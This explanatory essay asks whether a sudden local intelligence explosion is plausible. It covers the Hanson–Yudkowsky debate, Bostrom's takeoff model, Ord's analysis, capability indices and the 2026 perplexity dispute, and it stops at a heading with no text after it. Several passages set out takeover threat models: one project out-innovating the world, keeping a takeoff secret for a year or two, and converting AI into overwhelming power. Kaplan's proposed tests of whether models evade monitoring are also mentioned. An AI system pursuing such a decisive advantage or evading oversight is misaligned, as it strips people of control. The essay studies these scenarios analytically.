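# Whether a sudden local intelligence explosion is plausible even if machines steadily surpass humans at mental tasks

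## The difference between steady progress and a sudden local explosion

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems do so much of the work of improving AI that years of advances arrive within months or less. It is local, or a "foom", if it happens inside one project and leaves the rest of the world far behind. In 2014 the economist Robin Hanson found it plausible that machines would do more and more kinds of mental work better than people, until they were better at nearly all of it. He also granted that smarter machines might greatly speed up the whole economy, and unevenly. But he thought a local explosion would be implausibly uneven, because a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources would have to build a machine that went within weeks from losing to one human with ordinary tools to taking over the world.

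The question is relevant in late 2026 because AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this change took little more than a year. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the paper, so people inside the companies that would have to cause an explosion now treat it as a serious possibility.

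### How people build and improve AI systems

A present-day AI system is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers that a computer combines with an input (a question, a file of code) to work out an output. Training sets those numbers. Computers run the network on enormous amounts of text, or on tasks whose answers a program can check, and repeatedly adjust the numbers slightly to improve the results. A large training run can take three months or more. After that, the developer can run many copies of the system at once, each on separate work. Training systems, running them and trying out new ideas all take computing power, or compute, so a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI systems of its time) has to divide its compute among them.

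AI researchers try to make the next system better by improving hardware and software. Improving hardware means getting faster chips and more of them. Software includes the algorithms, data, code and training methods that determine how much ability a system gets from a given amount of compute. Researchers usually try a new training method on a small network first, then on a larger one if it works, so developing an idea takes compute as well as thought. Software matters more for how fast AI can improve, because better chips have to wait for factories, which can take years, while a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once.

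Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. It is already happening in a modest form. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company moved from people writing code themselves, to chatbots supplying short snippets, to agents writing and editing whole files. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term very broadly, to cover everything from AI helping humans who do almost all the work to AI doing all of it. He includes loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. On this usage, a company can truthfully say that it practises recursive self-improvement even if nothing like an explosion is happening.

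### Four separate claims

*AI takeoff*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines a "hard takeoff" or "FOOM" as a rise in capability that is fast, abrupt and local. Combining these properties in one term can be confusing, so it helps to separate four claims.

1. Machines surpass humans across mental tasks. Software comes to read scans better than radiologists do, then to draft better contracts than lawyers, and so on until people lead at almost nothing.
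2. AI progress accelerates. An advance that used to take three years takes two and a half, and the next one of the same size takes two.
3. The acceleration is sudden. Advances that would have filled a decade arrive between January and June.
4. It is local. Those advances arrive inside one company, while every other company is still selling last year's product.

Machines could overtake people in one occupation after another at an even pace, without a sudden local explosion. Progress might stay steady even after AI systems take over AI research, as long as new ideas become harder to find as fast as the researchers become better at finding them. In 2014, Hanson expected roughly this kind of progress in software, with cheaper hardware, growing libraries of programs, and machines that might rival human abilities in centuries. That estimate now looks far too long. Chan and colleagues report that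 the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they managed tasks of a few seconds. But a mistaken date does not undermine Hanson's distinction between steady progress and a local explosion, because machines could surpass people early and still do it step by step, in many firms at once.

A well-known definition of acceleration without a sudden jump comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In 2018 he proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) stresses that this would still be extremely rapid by historical standards. The world economy now takes about fifteen years to double, so even a slow takeoff means growth nearly four times as fast as today's.

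The word "gradual" can mislead, because progress without jumps can still be very fast. Tom Davidson, who models AI progress from the growth of compute, predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the side of Mount Everest, where every point is close in height to the points beside it but the slope is very steep. For Hanson's dispute, suddenness depends on how much progress happens within a few months, not on whether the curve has a break.

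Hanson expects something close to an explosion, but not a local one. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition of roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries, and may afterwards double every few months or faster. That change would be drastic, but many firms and countries would share in it.

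*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a different argument for a worldwide speed-up. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total mental work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once the AI total rivals the human one, growth in the combined effort must jump, and the paper argues that this would be enough to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Every quantity in the argument is a worldwide total, so it would hold equally well if there were twenty evenly matched companies.

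A worldwide explosion could look local in its early stages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that AI progress might speed up inside the laboratories before much of it reaches the economy. Outsiders would then see little of it. But a gap between the laboratories and the public is not enough for foom, which also requires one project to leave the other laboratories behind.

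### From Good to Bostrom

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" follow an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, a prediction that has held up well. He also thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under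 control.

Ord spells out the step that Good left implicit, in which each system builds a successor that is better at AI research. The argument goes straight from machines surpassing humans at every task to an explosion, but Good does not say in his famous passage how much better each machine is than the last, how long each takes to build, or whether the machines belong to one owner or to thousands.

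Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, tried to fill in the first part in a debate with Hanson on their shared blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts, along with guest contributions by James Miller and Carl Shulman and the transcript of a live rematch in 2011. Yudkowsky started from the difference between spending the interest on a bond and reinvesting it. If the interest is spent, the capital stays constant and the total return grows linearly, y = m·t. If it is reinvested, the rate of growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = m·y, and the total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky argued that human technology already compounds in this way, although researchers' brains stay the same. Once the researchers themselves are improving, he argued, the process should either peter out rapidly or shoot upwards, because anything in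 between would require an oddly exact law of diminishing returns.

The points so far concern acceleration and suddenness. Yudkowsky argued for locality in a separate post. He said that AI programs with different designs cannot easily exchange what they have learned or the improvements they make to their code, so the gains tend to stay in the system that produced them. He contrasted this with a "collective FOOM", in which many specialised AIs trade skills and none could do the whole job alone. He took this to be Hanson's view but warned that he might have it wrong.

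Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that improves the tools it uses to improve its tools. It keeps the main gains to itself and plans to expand only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a company had even a tiny chance. He was doubtful because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community rather than one team.

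The two also disagreed about how much the length of a takeoff matters. Yudkowsky wrote that a takeoff lasting two years would support his argument as well as one lasting a week. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of. So a takeoff can be local even if it takes longer than days, though a longer one depends more on secrecy.

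The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book Hanson was reviewing when he drew his distinction. Bostrom graphs one system's ability as a curve that rises past several levels. The human baseline is what a representative adult can do with the information and technology now available in developed countries. After the crossover, the system's own actions, rather than the work of outsiders, drive most of its improvement. The civilization baseline equals the combined intellectual ability of present-day humanity, and strong superintelligence lies above it. Hanson took the flat lines on Bostrom's graph to mean that the project building the system shares nothing and that the tools available to everyone else hardly improve while the system improves.

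The speed of the climb follows from a simple ratio, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve by adding effort. Bostrom expected effort to rise once a machine reached human level and drew in money and talent, and to rise again after the crossover, when the machine would supply the effort itself. He thought recalcitrance was likely to fall. A fast takeoff from human level to superintelligence would last minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely without excluding a slow one. (Hanson's "weeks" fall into the gap between fast and moderate.)

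Whether a sudden local explosion is plausible depends largely on crossover, the point where a project's own work drives most of its improvement. Ordinary companies are a long way from it. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google as an example. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its work time. Its next improvement then arrives about 1.0005 times as fast, a feedback loop that would take a very long time to notice. The guide also compares two imaginary projects, each a tenth the size of the world and growing at the same initial pace. The one that supplies all its own improvements takes off much sooner. The one that starts out relying mostly on the world doesn't reach crossover until it is as large as the world, when it is hardly a small project.

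Bostrom's case for a single winner depends on the takeoff being short compared with the lag between rivals. He expected the lags between competing projects to resemble those between countries building nuclear weapons and rockets, which ran to years or decades. A six-month takeoff guarantees that the first project finishes alone if its nearest rival is two years behind, but not if the rival is two months behind.

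### Acceleration without the lone project

Economists and forecasters now mostly ask whether AI progress will accelerate, and they tend to picture this happening at several companies at once. Their questions matter even if no single project pulls ahead. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that every major American laboratory will automate large parts of its research, with the effective workforce of each growing from thousands to hundreds of thousands. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also start from the plans of several laboratories, then consider what abundant machine intelligence might do for the rest of the economy. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, says in *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that it studies recursive self-improvement because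 capabilities have grown rapidly for five years and it wants to know whether to expect an acceleration.

Newer work still considers whether one actor could pull far ahead, but the contest it describes is between large rivals. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, though the spread of capabilities to others might preserve the balance. The starting point also differs from the one Hanson had in mind in 2014, because frontier AI companies together now deploy more capital, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined.

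## Intelligence as average ability across mental tasks

Hanson's doubts about a local explosion begin with the meaning of "intelligence". In 2014 he wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the word just means an ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them. On this view, intelligence is like a decathlon score. The score is useful for comparing athletes, but it is a sum of points from ten events, and an athlete can raise it only by getting better at some of those events.

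### Defining the average

To state the idea exactly, choose a list of n mental tasks. Let sᵢ stand for a system's score on task i and wᵢ for the weight of that task, with the weights adding up to 1. Average task ability is then the weighted mean

A = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Anyone who calculates average ability, A, has to decide which tasks to include, how much weight to give each one and what units to score them in. Hanson seems to weight tasks by their monetary value, since he was counting "by economic value" when he wrote that humans do most of the mental tasks worth doing. A general or a headteacher might weight them differently. These choices can change which of two systems ranks as more intelligent. The scores in this table are invented.

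| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Translating documents (% of jobs done correctly) | 98 | 80 |
| Drafting contracts (%) | 50 | 75 |
| AI research (%) | 50 | 75 |
| Average with equal weights | 66 | 76.7 |
| Average if translation counts for 80% and the others for 10% each | 88.4 | 79 |
| Average number of jobs per failure, with equal weights | 18 | 4.3 |

With equal weights, Y leads by more than ten points. X leads if translation counts for most of the total. X also leads with equal weights if each score is the number of jobs a system does per failure. A system that succeeds 98% of the time fails once in 50 jobs, and one that succeeds 80% of the time fails once in 5, so a gap of 18 percentage points becomes a tenfold one. This change of scale doesn't affect which system is better on each task, but it changes the overall order because it stretches some gaps more than others before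 the scores are averaged.

Weights based on economic value also change over time. Suppose machines make translation so cheap that its weight falls from 80% to a third, with the other two tasks splitting the rest equally in both cases. X's average then drops from 88.4 to 66, even though X translates as well as before.

### What a rising average leaves open

As long as the weights stay fixed, A rises at the weighted mean of the rates at which the separate scores rise. If every score rises by 3 points a year, so does A, even after it passes the human level. A is only an average, so it cannot itself make the scores rise faster. For A to accelerate, at least one of the scores has to affect how fast the scores rise, which is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

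A machine can also beat people on average without beating them at everything. Suppose a person scores 70 on each task in the table. With the weights that favour translation, X averages 88.4, yet it is worse than this person at both contracts and AI research. So machines could pass the human average years before or years after they can do AI research.

The average also leaves out how much time, data and compute a system needed to reach its scores, which may differ greatly between two systems with the same scores. The AI researcher François Chollet, whose view Ord discusses, holds that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new abilities, so a proper measure would divide ability by the resources used to acquire it. A system that learned chess from a hundred games would then count as more intelligent than an equally strong player that needed a hundred million.

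If intelligence is only the average of a machine's abilities across mental tasks, high intelligence doesn't explain its success at any one task, just as a high decathlon total doesn't explain why an athlete threw the javelin well. It would explain that success if a single general skill were responsible for performance on most tasks, but psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether the correlations between abilities are evidence of one.

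### The Betterness Explosion

Hanson made the point with a parody in a 2011 post, "The Betterness Explosion". In it, people everywhere struggle to make a few things slightly better only because they lack a grand theory of betterness, until somebody discovers the beginnings of one. The discoverer uses the theory to become healthier, richer and better organised, and to improve the theory itself. After several rounds, the discoverer is so much better than everyone else at business, politics and war that they could own or conquer the world. It would therefore matter a great deal that the first person to find the theory was kind. Hanson then remarked that people who worry about an intelligence explosion tell much the same story, with "intelligence" in place of "betterness".

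The story sounds silly because we use "better" for many unlike things. A better joke and a better bridge have nothing in common for a theory to explain, so getting better at jokes doesn't help with bridges. Using one word for many kinds of improvement is therefore no reason to expect each kind to help the others. Someone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to identify what improves and explain why improving it once makes it easier to improve again.

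This is a fair demand, but it may be easier to meet for intelligence than for betterness, which depends on what people want. A computer can check whether a program has predicted the next word or found a valid proof, and there could well be general methods for getting such things right. Thousands of people also do AI research as a job, which a machine can be good or bad at, whereas there is no profession of betterness research.

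### Machine design as a special task

Good's argument already contained a reply of this kind. Its second step, that a machine better than people at everything can also design better machines, picks out one task from the average and gives it a role that the others lack. A system that improves at translation produces better translations, whereas one that improves at AI research can help to produce a successor that is better at translation, at contracts and at AI research too. If s_d is the score for AI research, each of the scores rises at a rate that depends on it:

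dsᵢ/dt = fᵢ(s_d)

The average A does not appear on the right-hand side, so of the two invented systems, Y would speed up progress more, even with the weights that make X look more intelligent.

Hanson accepts part of this. He calls software innovation an important mental task and allows that better software can make it easier to write more software. But he denies that there is any "one place to improve" intelligence. His opponents can reply by pointing to something definite, Good's second step.

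A machine that was very bad at poetry and law could start an intelligence explosion if it were good enough at AI research, so an explosion could come before machines surpass people at nearly everything. Machines that surpass people only in other occupations would not bring an explosion closer. But if machines eventually become better at nearly every mental task, it would be odd if AI research remained an exception.

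AI research consists of many tasks, such as thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results, so an AI's average ability at research also depends on how those tasks are weighted. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that a sudden change could come from AI taking part in just one kind of work, finding better algorithms for pretraining. (Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training, in which a network learns to predict a very large body of text.) He thinks the usual picture, in which AI gradually replaces human researchers at every stage, overlooks this possibility. He notes that simple insights in the field have sometimes gone unnoticed for years, and thinks it conceivable that AI will produce many such insights in a short time, as soon as 2027.

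Even with the right component, Good's conclusion needs a premise about how much each machine improves on its maker. Suppose a machine with a research skill of 100 builds one with a skill of 110, which builds one with 115, which builds one with 117.5, so that each gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but none reaches 120. If each machine is instead 10% better than its maker, skill doubles every seven generations or so.

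How sudden this is depends on how long a generation takes, which is central to Ord's analysis. If each machine takes a week to build its successor, skill doubles in under two months. If each takes two years, doubling takes about fifteen years, no faster than the world economy. If ten rivals went through the series at the same pace, none would get far ahead of the others.

### Growth rates depend on the scale

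It is not obvious what doubling research skill would mean. Ord identifies two difficulties in assigning numbers to intelligence. First, people who agree that intelligence is real and important still disagree about what it is and how to weight its parts, so they may be unable to rank AI systems. Second, even a complete ranking that everyone accepted would not determine what numbers to give the systems. Ord thinks this second difficulty gets much less attention than it should.

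Ord uses chess as an example. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, which he calls strength. A player with ten times another's strength has ten-to-one odds of winning and an Elo rating 400 points higher. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore multiplies its strength by ten each decade. The same improvement in play is linear in Elo and exponential in strength.

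Let A be one measure of intelligence and let B = log A be another. If A grows exponentially, so that dA/dt = kA, then dB/dt = (1/A)·dA/dt = k, so B rises by the same amount every year. Even growth faster than any exponential can become linear on a different scale. If A is e raised to the power eᵗ, its logarithm is eᵗ, an ordinary exponential, and the logarithm of that is t, a straight line. So a claim that intelligence is growing "exponentially", or faster, has no definite meaning until the speaker says what the scale is and why it is the right one.

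In some models A becomes infinite at a definite date, which Ord calls singular growth. Growth of this kind remains singular under many changes of scale. Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. A and log A are similar because log A grows without limit exactly when A does. So if A becomes infinite by some date, log A does too, by the same date.

This no longer holds when one of the measures has a ceiling. If a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity, while the percentage of answers it gets right only reaches 100. Ord compares this with the first equations for a black hole, which gave an infinite value at its edge. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates.

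He gives the same warning about a widely used measure, METR's time horizon. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system can complete about half the time. The longest tasks in the test take people 16 hours, and METR does not use the test to estimate longer horizons. If METR could add longer tasks without limit and a system's horizon became infinite, the system would be perfectly reliable at one kind of routine computer work but might still be worse than a person at learning on the job or having original ideas.

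Whether an intelligence explosion has happened does not depend entirely on the choice of scale, because some comparisons need only dates. Suppose a company's AI systems build a successor by March that human researchers working alone would not have finished until 2031. The years saved are the same on every scale, since both dates refer to the same system. Similarly, a company that reaches in June the level the leader reached in January is five months behind, whether the level is measured in Elo, strength or anything else that ranks the systems in the same order. But nobody can observe when the human researchers would have finished, so the time saved is always an estimate.

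### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The nearest thing to a public measure of average task ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. The difficulty in making one is that old systems did not take the new tests, and new systems get nearly full marks on the old ones. As the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes, the index gets round this with item response theory, a method for placing the people who take tests and the tests themselves on a single scale. In its usual form the theory predicts that a system of capability C will get the following share of a test of difficulty D right:

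p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a measures how sharply the test separates strong systems from weak ones. A system gets half the questions right when C equals D. With a = 1, it gets 73% right when C is one unit above D, 88% at two units and 95% at three. A computer fits C, D and a to all the known results at once. The scores of two systems that never took the same test can then be compared, as long as results from other systems link their tests.

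The result is a weighted summary, but the weights do not reflect economic value. A test counts for more if it separates systems sharply, and for very little if it is far too easy or far too hard for the system being scored. The method also assumes that one number per system is enough, so the existence of an index is not evidence of a general skill.

As with Elo, each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor, because the formula gives those odds as e^(a(C − D)). Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models (systems trained to work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared in September 2024. It has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. The same record can also be described as exponential growth in the odds of getting a hard question right.

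The size of an acceleration also depends on the measure used. The best score on the index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI, whereas METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. Both accelerations came around the time developers turned to reasoning models.

### The dispute over perplexity

Pachocki wants AI companies to follow a simpler number that involves no test questions, the log-perplexity, or loss, for which lower is better. It is the average of −ln p over a text that the network has not seen, where p is the probability the network gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. A log-perplexity of 0.69, which is about ln 2, means that the network's uncertainty about the next token is on average equal to that of a fair coin toss.

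His case for the number challenges the idea that there is no one place to improve intelligence. He writes that modern AI's techniques for separate abilities mostly draw on what the network has already acquired from a single process, learning to predict text. GPT-3.5, which scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test text, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in written steps. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, one after another. Pachocki expects more abilities to emerge at about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which. Days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed using it, along with other tests, to set shared limits on how capable AI systems may become.

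Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but objects that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a network attempts tasks and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to good results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind his objection. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. At 14 points a year, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 amount to about a year and a half of progress, with hardly any change in loss.

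OpenAI's own graph supports Kaplan here. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from something other than lower perplexity. He also doubts that lower perplexity explains the leap in mathematics, since many other things were improving at the same time. Pachocki lists the neglect of later training among the weaknesses of his measure. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well perplexity measures intelligence. The evidence suggests there are at least two places to improve intelligence, which is still far fewer than the number of mental tasks.

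The problem of scale is also acute for perplexity. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This doesn't imply that the models' intelligence is growing seven times as fast, because no network could predict the text perfectly, and nobody knows how far above zero the floor is. If the floor were 0.6 (an invented figure), a step from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove 21% of the avoidable error, and a step from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44%. Measured from zero, the two steps look about equal, at 8% and 9%. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models near the floor.

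The shape of the curve is also open to some doubt. Mowshowitz reports that Ord worries it could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI concedes that its test text is small. The text comes from OpenAI's own code, and Pachocki grants that skill at predicting code was a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Choosing the text is much like choosing the weights in an average. Companies can compare their models if they use the same text and split it into tokens the same way. Microsoft did both, and its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

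A company could also make its models look worse than they are. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, and since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. Their more serious worry is that present networks may already be good enough for later training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems without breaking an agreed perplexity limit. Kaplan's alternative, as Faisal describes it, would combine a general index like Epoch's with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a separate measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

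Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reduces the feedback loop to three steps: a smaller number means a better model, clever ideas make the number smaller, and better models are better at having clever ideas. This is Good's argument with a measurable quantity added, and it depends on the same additional premises about returns, speed and rivals. OpenAI attributes most of the steep fall in its models' perplexity during 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

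## Hanson's argument against a local explosion

Hanson set out his argument most fully in "I Still Don't Get Foom", his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He had read a few dozen other reviews and found only two that mentioned his main difficulty with the book, so he presented it as a puzzle and ended by asking what he was missing. The post is informal, but its reasoning comes down to five premises about projects, the world and modules. (A module is a part of a brain or program that does one kind of mental work and combines with others to do whole tasks.)

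1. A system with broad ability needs thousands of good modules, so there is no one place to improve it.
2. To overtake the world, a project must innovate faster than the whole of the rest of the world.
3. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but this feedback helps outsiders nearly as much as it helps the project.
4. A new architecture (the overall plan by which a system's parts fit together) or a new theory of intelligence seldom makes a large difference.
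5. A project that isolates itself loses the revenue from selling its innovations, and may lose access to other people's.

A local explosion would require one project to increase its intelligence vastly faster than the rest of the world, and Hanson concluded that he could see no plausible way for this to happen.

Premise 1 comes from Hanson's view that brains and programs both rely on many modules. Evolution honed the modules in the human brain, and programmers have spent decades building libraries of them for computers. A machine that innovates well across many fields would need better versions of thousands of modules. Hanson thought this would take far more innovation than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce.

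For premise 4, Hanson drew on his own experience as an AI researcher. In nine years of work, ending in about 1994, he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. Researchers mostly rediscovered variations on old designs, and good ideas usually had to wait until hardware was cheap enough to support them. His experience predates large neural networks, so it is weak evidence about whether design matters more for them.

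Premise 5 is a reply to the suggestion that a project could get ahead by keeping its discoveries secret. Software firms usually sell access to an improvement and spend the proceeds on the next one, and a secretive project would lose that revenue. Hanson mentioned only this loss. The loss of other people's innovations is a weaker point, because a secretive company can still read published research and buy software. It loses only what others would have given it in exchange for its own discoveries.

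### The arithmetic of outrunning the world

Suppose a project has a share e of the world's innovation effort and gets k times as much innovation from each unit of effort as everyone else does. It produces k·e while the rest of the world produces 1 − e, so it matches the rest when

k = (1 − e) / e

| Project's share of the effort | Productivity needed to match everyone else combined |
|---|---|
| One thousandth | 999 times |
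| One hundredth | 99 times |
| One tenth | 9 times |
| One quarter | 3 times |
| One half | the same |

A project with one thousandth of the effort must therefore be about a thousand times as productive per unit of effort to match the rest, and even more productive to overtake it.

But a project can gain on the world long before it out-produces it. A firm that grows by 20% a year while the world grows by 5% is gaining ground, even if it adds far less in total, and successful start-ups often do this. The thousandfold requirement applies only as the project nears parity with the rest of the world. To reach parity from a thousandth of the rest of the world's size, the project has to double about ten times relative to everyone else (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Doing this in ten weeks means doubling every week while the world economy hardly grows.

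The project's share of the effort can also change. Once AI systems do the research, a project can add researchers by running more copies, which lowers the productivity it needs. But the project has to find the money for the compute those copies use.

One reader of Hanson's post replied that a project doesn't have to outdo the entire economy, only the rest of the AI industry. A company with a quarter of all AI research effort needs to be three times as productive as its competitors to match them combined, and only slightly more productive than a rival of equal size to start pulling away from it. The reader asked how many copies of the mathematician John von Neumann it would take to match everyone else's work on AI, and guessed fewer than ten and perhaps only one.

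That number is a guess, though Hanson might even accept it. He could agree that three machines as good as von Neumann would beat the whole industry, but doubt that one team would suddenly be able to build them while its rivals could build only machines as good as the physicist Richard Feynman. A local explosion also requires more than outdoing the other developers. Before its competitors caught up, the winner would still have to turn the best AI into overwhelming power against a world that has the factories and the armies.

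### Whether the conclusion follows

Hanson argues by elimination. A local explosion requires out-innovating the world, and the other premises remove ways of doing so: a single brilliant discovery (1 and 4), a feedback loop (3) and secrecy (5). If these were the only ways, the conclusion would be probable but not certain, because someone who expects foom can agree that new architectures *seldom* matter much and say that one exception would be enough.

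Premises 2, 3 and 5 count only against a local explosion. If ten equal companies all sped up together, none of them would have to outrun the world or hide its discoveries, and feedback that helps everyone would strengthen the shared acceleration. Only the obstacles in the premises about modules and architecture would slow all ten, and even those would not stop them if millions of AI researchers could improve thousands of modules at once. To rule out any explosion, Hanson would also need the premise that returns to research effort fall fast enough for the acceleration to fade. He doesn't offer it, which is consistent with his expectation that the world economy will one day double every few months.

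Premise 3 claims both that outsiders have an equally strong feedback loop of their own and that the project's improvements reach them. The first claim could be true without the second. In that case, if ability grows exponentially, a company that starts 5% ahead of its rival stays 5% ahead. But suppose ability grows in proportion to its own square, dA/dt = A², with the rival starting at 1 and the leader at 1.05. After 0.9 units of time the rival has reached 10 and the leader 19. After 0.95 units the rival has reached 20 and the leader 420. Real growth would run into limits before it got very far along such a curve, but the example shows that equally strong feedback does not always keep two companies close together. Growth like this helps a company that is already ahead, but a project with a thousandth of the world's resources would normally start well behind.

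Premise 1's step from "thousands of modules" to "no one place to improve" is also open to question. In another comment on Hanson's post, someone suggested that intelligence might have a simple core (some general way of learning) and a trick for applying it in many fields. Improving the core would then look, in Hanson's terms, like improving all the modules at once. Hanson had already answered this in the review, arguing that to be much better at learning, a project would have to be much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. The commenter thought this was false but conceded that, if it were true, Hanson would basically be right. So the number of modules matters less than whether one learning process can produce them all.

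Hanson later described brains in a way that fits poorly with his premise. *Our Future*, a collection of his posts on Arjun Panickssery's website, reprints "How Does Brain Code Differ?" from January 2019. There he calls brains *less* modular than human-written software. Programmers can write new code from scratch, but evolution had little room in the skull and had to keep reorganising what was already there. Over eons this produced a tangled whole that is hard to break into useful pieces and that owes its generality to better abstractions. He still thought it took an enormous amount of search to produce. That search supports his view that brains are hard to match, but the tangled structure makes it less clear that improving separate parts one after another is the way to match them.

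### The blacksmith and the brain emulation

Hanson illustrated his conclusion by describing a person in the year 1000 who has heard that something called "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful and that it involves iron and coal. This person might imagine a blacksmith who forges himself an industry, stands in the city square waving it about and commands everyone to bow down. We find this silly because we know that industry is spread across thousands of places, takes thousands of people to run and needed thousands of inventions. Hanson thinks people make the same kind of mistake when they imagine one project inventing a superintelligence.

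The blacksmith analogy works well against a lone inventor, but less well against a frontier developer in 2026, which already employs thousands of people and buys the products of a worldwide chip industry. Software also makes a local explosion more of a worry than the analogy suggests, because a finished program can run in a thousand places as soon as there are computers for it, whereas someone has to build every steel mill.

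Hanson allowed one exception, for brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a computer model of a particular human brain, which engineers would make by scanning the brain in fine detail and reproducing how its cells signal to one another. He thought a sudden gain was plausible here because an em that almost works is not very useful. A project might spend decades with nothing to sell, make one last improvement and then have a worker it could copy as often as its hardware allowed. The debate book by Hanson and colleagues includes his 2008 post "Emulations Go Foom" and replies from Carl Shulman.

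Premise 1 does not apply to ems because nobody has to invent the modules. Evolution and a human upbringing have already made them, and the project moves them into a machine all at once. A reader of one of Hanson's later posts pointed out that the first nuclear bomb was all-or-nothing in the same way. The many improvements behind it added nothing to the explosive yield until together they produced about 20 kilotons.

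Language models also take in much of what people have already worked out, since they learn from human writing. But partly successful language models were useful, and companies sold them years before the models could do research, so competitors could see what was coming and build their own. The exception for ems therefore gives little reason to expect a sudden local jump from language models.

### Why Hanson expects no master theory

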